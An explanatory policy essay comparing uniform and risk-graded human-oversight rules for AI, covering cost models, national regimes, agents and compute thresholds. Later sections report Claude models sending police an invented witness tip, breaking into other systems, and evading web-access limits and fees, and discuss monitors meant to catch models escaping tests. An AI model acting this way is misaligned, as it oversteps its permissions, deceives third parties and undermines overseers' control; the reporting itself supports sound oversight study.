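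A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though that isn't how long each officer had, because many people worked in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before. If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The number of people who reviewed the targets isn't public, so neither figure shows how careful the review was. An exercise goal described by Vision of Humanity would more clearly limit the time for review. The goal is 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, so even 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds per decision.

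The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and warns that they may rely on the system too much. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says AI sifts data in seconds so that leaders can make smarter decisions faster. Both could be right, since software that gathers information quickly could give an officer more time to think, but only if commanders don't use the time saved to strike more targets. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the public misunderstands AI's role in the strikes and that the deeper question is how much deliberation militaries are giving up for speed.

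In US military tests as of 2024, the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts about 84 percent, according to Tech Brew, so a careful reviewer could have corrected some of its errors. The software may have improved since.

One of the first day's targets was a school in a building that the Iranian military had once used. Newsweek reported in November that the strike killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had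 played, The Next Web reported in June.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. An old record could mislead an officer who has an hour to check it as easily as one who has a minute, and the people who maintain the records would then share responsibility. If the officer had no time to check, the commanders who set the pace share it too. Blaming the AI could excuse officials who ignored a warning. Blaming the person who made the final decision could also excuse everyone who shaped it beforehand.

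### How far requirement and effect come apart

In Anthropic's experiment, a person had to approve the dangerous command every time, but stopped it only about one time in seven. Giving a person the final say raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the bird experiment and lowered it by four percentage points in the same research team's hotel review experiment. A rule that required only human approval would treat all three arrangements as equal.

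Approval fatigue can also widen the gap as the requirement gets stricter. If a higher tier only adds approval prompts, reviewers may stop a smaller share of the dangerous actions, so the tier also has to improve the conditions for review, for example by reducing each reviewer's caseload. A uniform mandate has the same weakness across everything it covers.

Legislators could ask for evidence that human oversight works. The Parliament Magazine article argues that the AI Act should require companies to test their human oversight, much as they test the system itself. Providers would then have to show what share of serious errors their overseers catch under realistic workloads, and regulators could reject arrangements that catch very few.

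## When is one rule for every system better than a graded rule?

A graded rule saves reviewers' time, but it fails whenever someone puts a dangerous system in a low tier. A uniform mandate avoids that failure within its scope, but it makes people review many harmless systems. A small cost model shows how often systems must be misclassified before the uniform mandate becomes cheaper. The model's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them for real AI systems.

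### A simple cost model

Suppose a share q of AI systems is high-risk. Without review, each high-risk system causes expected harm H, and each low-risk system causes a smaller expected harm L. Reviewing a system costs c and prevents a fraction e of its harm. People review every system under the uniform rule, but only those classified as high-risk under the graded rule. The classification misses a share b of the high-risk systems and wrongly flags a share a of the low-risk ones.

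Flagged systems get the same review under both rules, so they cancel out of the comparison. The rules differ only for the systems that the graded rule leaves unreviewed:

- Missed high-risk systems make up q·b of the total. Reviewing one costs c and prevents harm of eH, so the uniform rule gains eH − c on each.
- Unflagged low-risk systems make up (1 − q)(1 − a) of the total. Reviewing one costs c but prevents only eL, so the uniform rule loses c − eL on each.

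The uniform rule therefore costs less overall when

q·b·(eH − c) > (1 − q)(1 − a)(c − eL)

Let q = 0.1, H = 1,000, L = 2, c = 10, e = 0.5 and a = 0.1. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are high-risk, and 810 are low-risk systems that the graded rule correctly leaves unreviewed. Reviewing those 810 costs 10 each and prevents harm worth 1 each, so the uniform rule wastes 7,290 on them. But it gains 490 on each high-risk system that the graded rule misses. The uniform rule is therefore better only if the graded rule misses more than about 15 high-risk systems, or 15 percent of them. The software in the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* missed 12 percent of high-risk scenarios, which is just under that threshold.

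This assumes that reviewers work equally well whether they see fewer than 200 systems or all 1,000. Suppose reviewing everything tires them, so that they prevent only 30 percent of the harm under the uniform rule but still 50 percent under the graded one. The break-even then rises to about 56 percent. The uniform rule still covers the systems that the classification misses, but it protects people less from the dangerous systems that the classification would have caught. If the classification missed nothing, that loss alone would come to 20,000, far more than the loss from wasted reviews.

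Real reviewers may tire much more than this. In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent over a long session. If e fell that far, the uniform rule would cost more than the graded rule, however many systems the graded rule missed, and more than having no review.

If review prevents only 10 percent of the harm under both rules, the break-even is about 88 percent. The uniform rule then gains 90 on each missed high-risk system and still loses nearly 10 on each harmless one. But even with perfect classification, the graded rule would leave 90 percent of the harm from high-risk systems in place, so either government would do better to improve the reviews than to argue about how many to require.

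| Change to the starting numbers | Share of high-risk systems the graded rule must miss before the uniform rule costs less |
|---|---|
| None | about 15% |
| Reviewing everything lowers e to 0.3, under the uniform rule only | about 56% |
| e is 0.1 under both rules | about 88% |
| A review costs 2 instead of 10 | about 2% |
| Half of the systems are high-risk | about 2% |
| One system in 100 is high-risk | the uniform rule always costs more |

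The last two rows matter most for anyone drafting a law. A uniform rule works well when most of the cases it covers are dangerous and badly when few are, so legislators who want one should define its scope narrowly.

### What the model leaves out

Classification is free in the model, but in practice companies pay lawyers and engineers to do it. If it cost 1 per system, the break-even would fall from 15 to about 13 percent, though deciding what a uniform rule covers also costs money.

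The model also leaves out two considerations that favour the uniform rule. First, it adds the cost of reviews to the harm from missed systems regardless of who bears them. Companies pay for the reviews, while the harm falls on people such as rejected job applicants, and a legislator may reasonably give that harm more weight. Second, it uses only expected harm, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion counts the same as a certain loss of 1,000, although many people would pay more to prevent the first.

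Other omissions favour the graded rule. Review can delay a useful system, and reviewers can introduce errors, so reviewing a harmless system may do more harm than good.

An organisation could also combine the two rules by reviewing every flagged system and a random tenth of the rest. In the example with 15 missed systems, the sample would probably find only one or two of them. But even one would give some evidence about b, which is unknown, by showing that the classification was letting dangerous systems through.

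### Grading and vagueness are separate choices

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice, between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers settle what it requires before anyone drives, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it required. Kaplow (1992) compares their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Since lawmakers write a rule once and people apply it many times, a rule seems the better choice for situations that come up often.

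It is tempting to treat uniform mandates as rules and graded oversight as a standard. But how finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate matter from when someone settles its content, as Kaplow explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). European law has examples of every combination:

| | Content settled in advance | Content settled case by case |
|---|---|---|
| **Same requirement for every case** | Two people must confirm a biometric match | A person must take part in decisions with "similarly significant" effects (Article 22 of the GDPR) |
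| **Requirement varies with risk** | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III | Oversight "commensurate with the risks" (Article 14 of the AI Act) |

A common complaint about graded oversight is that companies can't tell how much of it they need. This problem comes from vague standards, and legislators could fix it while keeping the tiers. They could replace "commensurate" with a number, such as the share of rejected job applications that a recruiter must read. As usually happens with fixed rules, the number would be too high for some employers and too low for others.

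### Low risks, and why regulators misjudge them

Financial, food and environmental regulators have used graded schemes for much longer than AI regulators. The approach has been central to British regulatory policy since 2005, according to Baldwin and Black (2016). Graded schemes are often weakest in the bottom tier. For *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) worked with the environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland. The regulators agreed that septic tanks and dry cleaners were low-risk, but disagreed about whether coal-fired power stations could be.

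Budgets can also influence the ratings. An agency may rate only as many risks "high" as it has the staff to handle, which raises b in the model. Divisions that compete for money may exaggerate their own risks, and an agency that collects higher fees from high-risk firms may exaggerate risks too. Both raise a. *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, cites fear of being blamed for a failure as another reason for high ratings. a and b may therefore change when a government changes its budget or its fees.

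Most regulated sites are low-risk, but their small harms can add up. Thousands of farms can ruin a river even when the waste from each does almost no damage. As with China's popular AI apps, this cumulative harm is a reason to monitor the lowest-risk tier, but not to have a person review everything in it. In the cost model, reviewing a low-risk system costs ten times what it saves, however many such systems there are.

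Black and Baldwin also separate activities that are harmless in themselves from those that are low-risk only because someone controls them. For example, an insurer's claims tool might rarely harm anyone because a careful employee checks its refusals. A regulator who sees few complaints might then put the tool in a low-risk tier. The insurer could then drop the check, and complaints would increase.

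### Staying just below the line

Thresholds give companies a reason to stay beneath them. In France, where many labour duties begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. AI and data rules create similar incentives. From September 2026, Chinese companies that handle fewer than 100,000 people's personal information can use simpler privacy procedures, according to Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A company with 99,000 customers therefore has a reason to stop growing or to count them less carefully.

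Moving below a threshold isn't always bad. A company that removes an agent's power to delete files in order to reach a lower tier has reduced the risk, which is the purpose of having tiers. But if it only rewrites the product description, the risk stays the same and b goes up.

Systems that slip under a threshold were probably close to it, so they tend to be less dangerous than the average high-risk system. Suppose each causes expected harm of 100 instead of 1,000. The uniform rule would then gain only 40 from reviewing each one, and even 100 of them would not make up for the 810 wasted reviews. Clustering is a much stronger argument for a uniform rule if companies can relabel their most dangerous products too.

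Uniform rules also have a boundary, and companies can escape them entirely by moving outside it. In several real mandates, much depends on where that boundary lies.

### Two people to confirm a face

The scope of the EU's two-person check for remote biometric identification is fairly easy to define. The check covers a camera system that searches a crowd for a wanted face, but not a passport gate that only compares a traveller with their own passport.

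A second reviewer makes sense in the cost model when the harm is serious. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three quarters. The second review costs another 10 and prevents a further quarter of the harm, so it lowers the total cost once the harm exceeds 40, as the harm from a wrongful arrest surely does.

It is doubtful that the two reviewers' errors are independent, because two people looking at the same pair of photographs may easily make the same mistake. A system that searches a large database returns the people who look most like the target, so its false matches are the ones most likely to fool a human as well. The word "separately" in the European Commission's text should at least stop the second reviewer from copying the first.

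The two-person check has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies whenever EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. A national parliament can therefore waive the check, though an individual police officer can't. In these fields a false match may lead to an arrest or a deportation. More serious potential harm calls for more checking, so the case for the exception has to rest on the harm caused by delay. That case is convincing when police are looking for an attacker in a railway station, but much less so for an asylum file that will wait a month anyway.

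### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Human control over nuclear weapons is the clearest case for a uniform rule. If H in the cost model were a million instead of 1,000, the uniform rule would be better once a graded rule missed about one or two high-risk systems in 10,000, and any classification of military software would probably miss more than that.

American law takes this approach, though only as a statement of policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an archived copy of part of the 2025 defence act, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A positive action means that nothing happens unless a person acts, so the human is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. The principle is satisfied even if that person gives the order after a false warning. The section sets no penalty. It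 also supports using AI for planning and for securing early warning networks, so software could still influence the information and options that reach the president.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same commitment. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Both governments put the commitment in writing, but it is a political statement that does not define "control" or provide a way to check whether either side keeps it.

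Two years later, the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen led to a broader claim with weaker evidence behind it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. China's account included a more general statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

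The scope isn't clear either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the deal as covering major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent's version would also cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. It is also unclear what "involved" would mean. The 2024 statement concerns one kind of decision, which leaders hope never to make, while the 2026 version would apply to thousands of decisions a day in wartime. Reviewers who face that many are the most likely to tire.

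### Physicians and insurance denials

California has a uniform mandate in health insurance. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer can't avoid this requirement by showing that its software is more accurate than its doctors.

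This rule requires a reviewer, whereas the state's general rules on automated decisions exempt a company from their other duties if it involves a capable reviewer.

The mandate targets the more harmful mistake. A wrong denial may leave a patient without cancer treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Because the ban covers denials, delays and changes, insurers seem free to let software approve straightforward requests. That spares physicians from reviewing many harmless cases and gives insurers a mild incentive to approve, because approvals take less work.

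There may still be many denials. A physician who has to decide 200 in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is little time to consider a patient's medical history. The law sets no minimum time, so its effect depends largely on how many physicians insurers employ.

### The human takeover that China dropped

China nearly adopted a uniform mandate for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact. The draft rules of December 2025 would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly stated that they intended suicide or self-harm.

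*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) calls this requirement "striking and logistically complicated". If an app had 10 million monthly users and one in 10,000 expressed such an intention each month, its staff would have to take over conversations 1,000 times a month, at any hour and without warning. The paper also reports legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. In the cost model, e would then be negative for some users, and requiring the takeover every time would harm them.

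The final measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, contain no duty of human takeover. Instead, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider that detects a threat to a user's life or a major financial loss must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. For extreme emotions short of that, the chatbot must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. Li writes that providers must escalate emergencies to human agents, but the final text doesn't require this. The provider must still involve a person in an emergency, but that person is someone who knows the user rather than a company employee. This may be kinder, though not if the guardian is causing the user's distress.

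Even the draft's uniform duty depended on classification, because software had to detect that a user was in danger before a person could take over. A user who hinted at suicide without stating it would have fallen outside the rule, and the final version has the same weakness.

The measures also show how companies respond to the edge of a rule's scope. The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and other services without continuing emotional interaction. Quartz (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba rolled back features that let users create chatbots with a lasting identity, such as a romantic partner or a study tutor. Losing a companion may be the best outcome for someone who relied on it to their detriment, but a student who lost a tutor gained nothing. Both withdrawals would count as improvements under the cost model, because it includes the harm that systems do but not their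 benefits.

Providers have less to gain by staying small, because they must carry out a safety assessment before they launch such a service, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

### Which decisions suit a uniform rule

The strongest of these mandates address grave or hard-to-reverse harm, have an easily defined scope, and cover few cases. Each feature corresponds to part of the cost model. When harm is grave, a uniform rule does more good by catching each case that a graded rule would miss. A clear scope keeps harmless cases out and leaves companies less room to argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. With few cases to review, reviewers can stay attentive.

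| Mandate | Harm | Scope | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Catastrophic and irreversible | One kind of decision | Almost none |
| EU two-person check | Wrongful arrest or exclusion | Clear, but with broad exceptions | Depends on how widely deployers use it |
| California insurance denials | Untreated illness | Clear | Many |
| China's draft takeover duty | Death | Depends on software detecting intent | Many for a popular app |
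| Military AI, as Bessent described it | From trivial to catastrophic | Undefined | Thousands a day in wartime |

Only the nuclear decision has all three features. California's mandate shows that a uniform rule can be reasonable even when there are many cases, but only if someone pays for enough reviewers. Governments could improve the military commitment by limiting it to decisions to attack people, which would exclude the fuel deliveries. At the pace of the first day in Iran, that would still leave up to a thousand decisions a day. A written commitment would need to specify how much time an officer must have for each.

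## Can a tier set in advance fit an AI agent?

A tier set in advance works best for a system that keeps doing the same task. An AI agent can switch tasks several times a day, so a tier based on its purpose may soon be wrong. Singapore and China propose grading an agent's individual actions instead. This suits agents better, but it requires a person or software to classify thousands of actions a day.

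### How an agent outgrows its purpose

Suppose a company gives its managers an office agent that can handle email, open shared files and browse the web. A manager asks it to draft a reply to a supplier, a task that carries almost no duties under the EU's AI Act. Half an hour later, without any change to the agent's settings, the manager points it to a folder of 80 job applications and asks whom to interview, a task the Act lists as high-risk.

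The agent's abilities can change too. An employee might connect it to the payroll system, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. IMDA advises organisations to define which changes trigger a new review, because a change to one agent can affect others that work with it.

Harm can also build up over several steps that each look harmless. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent makes up an inventory figure, and later steps use it to order far too much or too little stock. In another, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent is doing its job, so a risk assessment of either alone would probably find nothing wrong.

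### The same agent under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the office agent's tier depends largely on the purpose its maker stated. If the maker advertised it for any office task and didn't consistently exclude recruitment, the agent could count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, even if most customers use it only for email.

If the maker did exclude recruitment, its duties can pass to the employer. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The employer would then need to set up risk management, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before using the agent to rank anyone. The original maker must normally supply information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out turning its product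 into a high-risk system, which would leave the employer without documents it needs to fulfil its new duties.

The Act doesn't specify whether a single request from one manager changes a system's intended purpose. Setting up an agent to sift CVs every week probably does. A one-off request looks more like misuse of an office tool, and if the law treats it that way, the employer doesn't become a provider. The 80 applicants would then have less protection than people screened by a weekly agent, although the agent ranked them in the same way.

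The draft guidelines would stop an employer from splitting hiring among three agents to exempt each one. They wouldn't cover a chain of steps that ends with an agent deleting a customer database, because that isn't a listed use.

Baum and Laux's test of whether a person is a gate or a switch can give different results for one agent. The agent might wait for approval before it sends an email but rank applicants with nobody watching. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system as a whole, and it is hard to give one answer when oversight varies by task. The balance Teichmann finds in the Act doesn't settle the agent's tier either. Treating every general-purpose agent as high-risk would protect the applicants, but it would also impose the full requirements on a tool that mostly drafts emails.

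Companies can avoid some of these problems by building narrower agents. IMDA suggests separating them by function, such as IT support and human resources. In its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it also advises against creating a single "all-powerful" agent. An email agent without access to the applications folder can't rank the applicants unless a manager pastes their CVs into a message.

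### Grading actions instead of agents

Singapore's checkpoints make an agent stop before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and China sorts decisions into three classes by who may make them. Under either approach, the office agent could draft the reply to the supplier by itself but might need approval to send it, and nobody would have to predict which jobs the agent will do next month.

As with Tencent's coding agent, the type of action can be a poor guide to the stakes. Submitting a web form could mean signing up for a newsletter or accusing someone of a crime. Software can distinguish the two only by analyzing the form and the consequences of submitting it, which is much of what a human reviewer would do.

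An agent can also stay below a threshold at every step. If payments above €500 need approval, ten payments of €400 to the same supplier need none. A ceiling on the total, like the one in Terminal 3's payroll system, would catch this. For less obvious sequences of actions, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. A company could use the map to write rules about such sequences, such as requiring approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read both a confidential file and an unfamiliar website.

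### What 5,000 actions a day would require

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and sends 1 percent of them to a person, who spends three minutes on each. Those 50 requests take 2.5 hours. Ten such agents would create 25 hours of work a day, slightly more than three people can do in eight-hour days.

| Share of actions sent for approval | Human time per day, one agent | Human time per day, ten agents |
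|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 5% | 12.5 hours | 125 hours |
| 100% | 250 hours | 2,500 hours |

These figures assume that the software sends the right 1 percent. If it classifies each action correctly 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. Over a day of 5,000 actions, the chance is more than 99 percent, with five errors expected. To bring the daily chance below 1 percent, the software would have to average no more than about one error per 500,000 actions.

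Many of these errors would be harmless. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 daily actions need approval. If the software is 99.9 percent accurate on both kinds of action, it will miss one that needs approval about every 20 days and needlessly stop about five harmless actions a day. Many offices could accept that. But software that missed five of the 50 every day and made no other mistakes would also be 99.9 percent accurate overall, and software that never asked for approval would be 99 percent accurate. A company choosing such software should ask what share of the actions needing approval it misses.

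Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Software that misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it every time, so a company might see no errors for weeks and then hundreds in a day. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page will also look for actions the software wrongly allows.

### Controls that need less human time

The easiest control is to limit what the agent can do. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, for a limited time or session, and never more access than the person it works for has. It also recommends testing the limits by attempting forbidden actions. However, an agent needs some power to be useful, and it can misuse that power.

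Refusal by default covers actions that nobody thought to classify. But it causes delay, which can be harmful if, for example, the agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new system.

A company can also check a random sample of the actions that nobody approved. Reviewing 1 percent of them would take roughly another 2.5 hours a day per agent. If a fault affects 100 actions a day, the sample has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them on the first day and a 95 percent chance within three days. But it has only a 1 percent chance of including a mistake that the agent makes once. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones, and it finds them only after the agent has acted.

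Gradual roll-out, which IMDA also recommends, limits the damage while a company learns how the agent behaves. But showing that an agent is safe takes a long time. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions a day for a month and makes no serious mistakes. Those 3,000 actions are still consistent with a true rate of serious mistakes of up to about one in 1,000 (at 95 percent confidence). If the agent then took 5,000 actions a day, that rate would mean up to about five serious mistakes daily.

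### Does an automated monitor count as human oversight?

Automated monitors can check every action, and they may do it better than people, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another monitor, which looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

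Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, so such a monitor doesn't meet it alone but can be part of an arrangement that does. The draft European standard on human oversight includes intervention triggered by an alert, so a monitor that warns a trained person in time to stop the agent would support human-over-the-loop oversight. If the monitor blocks the action and nobody ever reads the alert, it is a technical safeguard rather than human oversight, even if it works very well.

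The guidance from Singapore and China also keeps people involved. IMDA describes automated monitoring, including agents that watch other agents, as a complement to human oversight. China's Opinions on agents call for "human-machine collaborative review", according to the translation by Geopolitechs, but don't divide the work between people and machines.

The distinction matters because people still have to decide what the monitor looks for and find out what it misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. Anthropic's automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered these transcripts only in August, while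 assembling files for an outside evaluator.

It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the first scan flagged. At three minutes per transcript, that review would have taken people 460,000 hours, or about a year's work for 230 full-time staff. Software was the only practical option, but a model that reviews transcripts from related models may have the same blind spots as those models. A person could check for this by reading a sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

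### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked the public for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in and submitted the page's form. The page contained no description of the killer, but the model's invented message included the line "I recall seeing someone matching the description", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

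Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. It had in effect graded actions in advance, and its list of dangerous ones was incomplete. Because the list contained prohibitions, anything left off it was allowed. If Anthropic had listed permitted actions instead, leaving out form submission would have stopped the model.

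The tip did little damage. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Anthropic found it only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. If those dates are right, detection took 72 days and notification another nine. A detective who had received the tip could have spent that time looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

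The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web access tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

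In another case, Fortune reports, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction to stop is a weak checkpoint if the agent can ignore it, which is why IMDA prefers limits that software enforces. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

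Anthropic's own priorities may explain part of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests in which models were not supposed to have internet access. The review later expanded to tests where access was intended, but at first it covered only incidents as severe as the earlier break-ins, and milder cases came last. This was a sensible use of limited time, and graded oversight normally works this way, but a mistake in the lowest tier can go unnoticed for a long time as a result.

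Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of test runs affected. Without these figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude does such things once in a thousand runs or once in a million, and the arithmetic above depends heavily on that rate.

### Which tier would the test have had?

None of the four regimes would clearly have required a person to approve the tip before the model sent it.

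| Regime | Likely treatment before the test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Not high-risk | Trying out tasks on random web pages isn't a listed use, and the law enforcement category covers AI used by or for the police, not AI that writes to them |
| United States | No tier | The federal memorandum covers agencies' own AI, while California's and Colorado's rules cover significant decisions about people |
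| China | Probably lower-risk | The test had no sensitive setting that anyone could name beforehand |
| Singapore | Several warning signs, but the company chooses the level of oversight | The agent planned its own work, used the open web and could send messages that it couldn't take back |

The AI Act also largely excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market. Anthropic was already selling Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exclusion might not have applied, but the test still wouldn't have been high-risk. China's ethics rules might have required a committee to review the research, but a committee considering "tasks on random web pages" would probably not have thought of murder tips.

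Singapore's framework comes closest because it takes into account what an agent can do as well as what it is for. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. A company that followed this advice would have had someone check the form, and almost anyone would have refused to send the police an invented witness statement. But the framework is voluntary, and a company might have decided that approving every form would defeat the purpose of an automated test.

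After the incident, Anthropic adopted a uniform rule, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in its report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how the tools would handle an action nobody has thought of. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the White House now requires disclosure of such incidents. This requirement may shorten the next delay, but only once a company has noticed that something went wrong.

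### Can action-level tiers scale?

Human oversight can arguably scale to agents because most of their actions are trivial. Reading a file or searching a page rarely needs human review, and software can block obviously dangerous actions automatically. The time people spend on review then depends on the number of doubtful actions rather than the total. When a reviewer finds a gap in the rules, the company can close it for all its agents at once. People can also approve a plan instead of each step, and Claude Code users seem to look at plans much more critically than at single commands.

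The argument that they can't scale is that the number of agents grows faster than the number of reviewers. A company with 100 agents like the one above would need 250 hours of review a day, or about 31 full-time staff. To manage with 2.5 hours a day, it would have to cut the share of actions sent for approval from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, or one action per agent every two days. The software would then make nearly all the decisions about risk, and the company would have a strong financial reason to believe it was right.

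Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different harms. Action-level tiers can scale for harms a company can describe in advance and software can recognise, such as large payments, deleted files and access to restricted data. They scale badly when the harm depends on what an action means to someone else, as it did with the false tip.

Action-level rules can also miss the harm that purpose-based tiers handle best. When the office agent ranks the 80 applicants, it only reads files and writes a list. Both actions are reversible and neither looks dangerous, so an action-level rule might never stop the agent. Under the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the task would at least count as hiring. A company that uses general-purpose agents therefore needs a way to notice when their purpose changes, even if the company grades every action.

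## Can a frontier model be tiered before its risk is known?

A hiring tool's tier depends on what the tool is for, and a checkpoint depends on what an agent is about to do. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It has no single purpose, and even its developer can't list everything it can do before people start using it. Regulators therefore sort these models by proxies for risk, mainly the amount of computation used in training. Another proxy is whether the model has reached a level of capability that its developer has defined as dangerous.

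### The compute line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That would put it just inside the top tier of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act reserves this tier for models with systemic risk, mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations qualifies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays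 in the tier unless the Commission agrees. This is stricter than the Act's treatment of high-risk uses, where a provider can exempt its own system without approval.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation.

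California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, set the line ten times higher.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Company size | No minimum | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Can a developer argue its way out? | Yes, to the Commission | No | No |
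| Can an authority add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. The figure is also hard to dispute, unlike the meaning of "a principal basis" or "commensurate".

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models are above either line, because leading developers rarely disclose their compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by June 2025. It separately projected about ten above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American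 one.

### Why compute is a poor measure of risk

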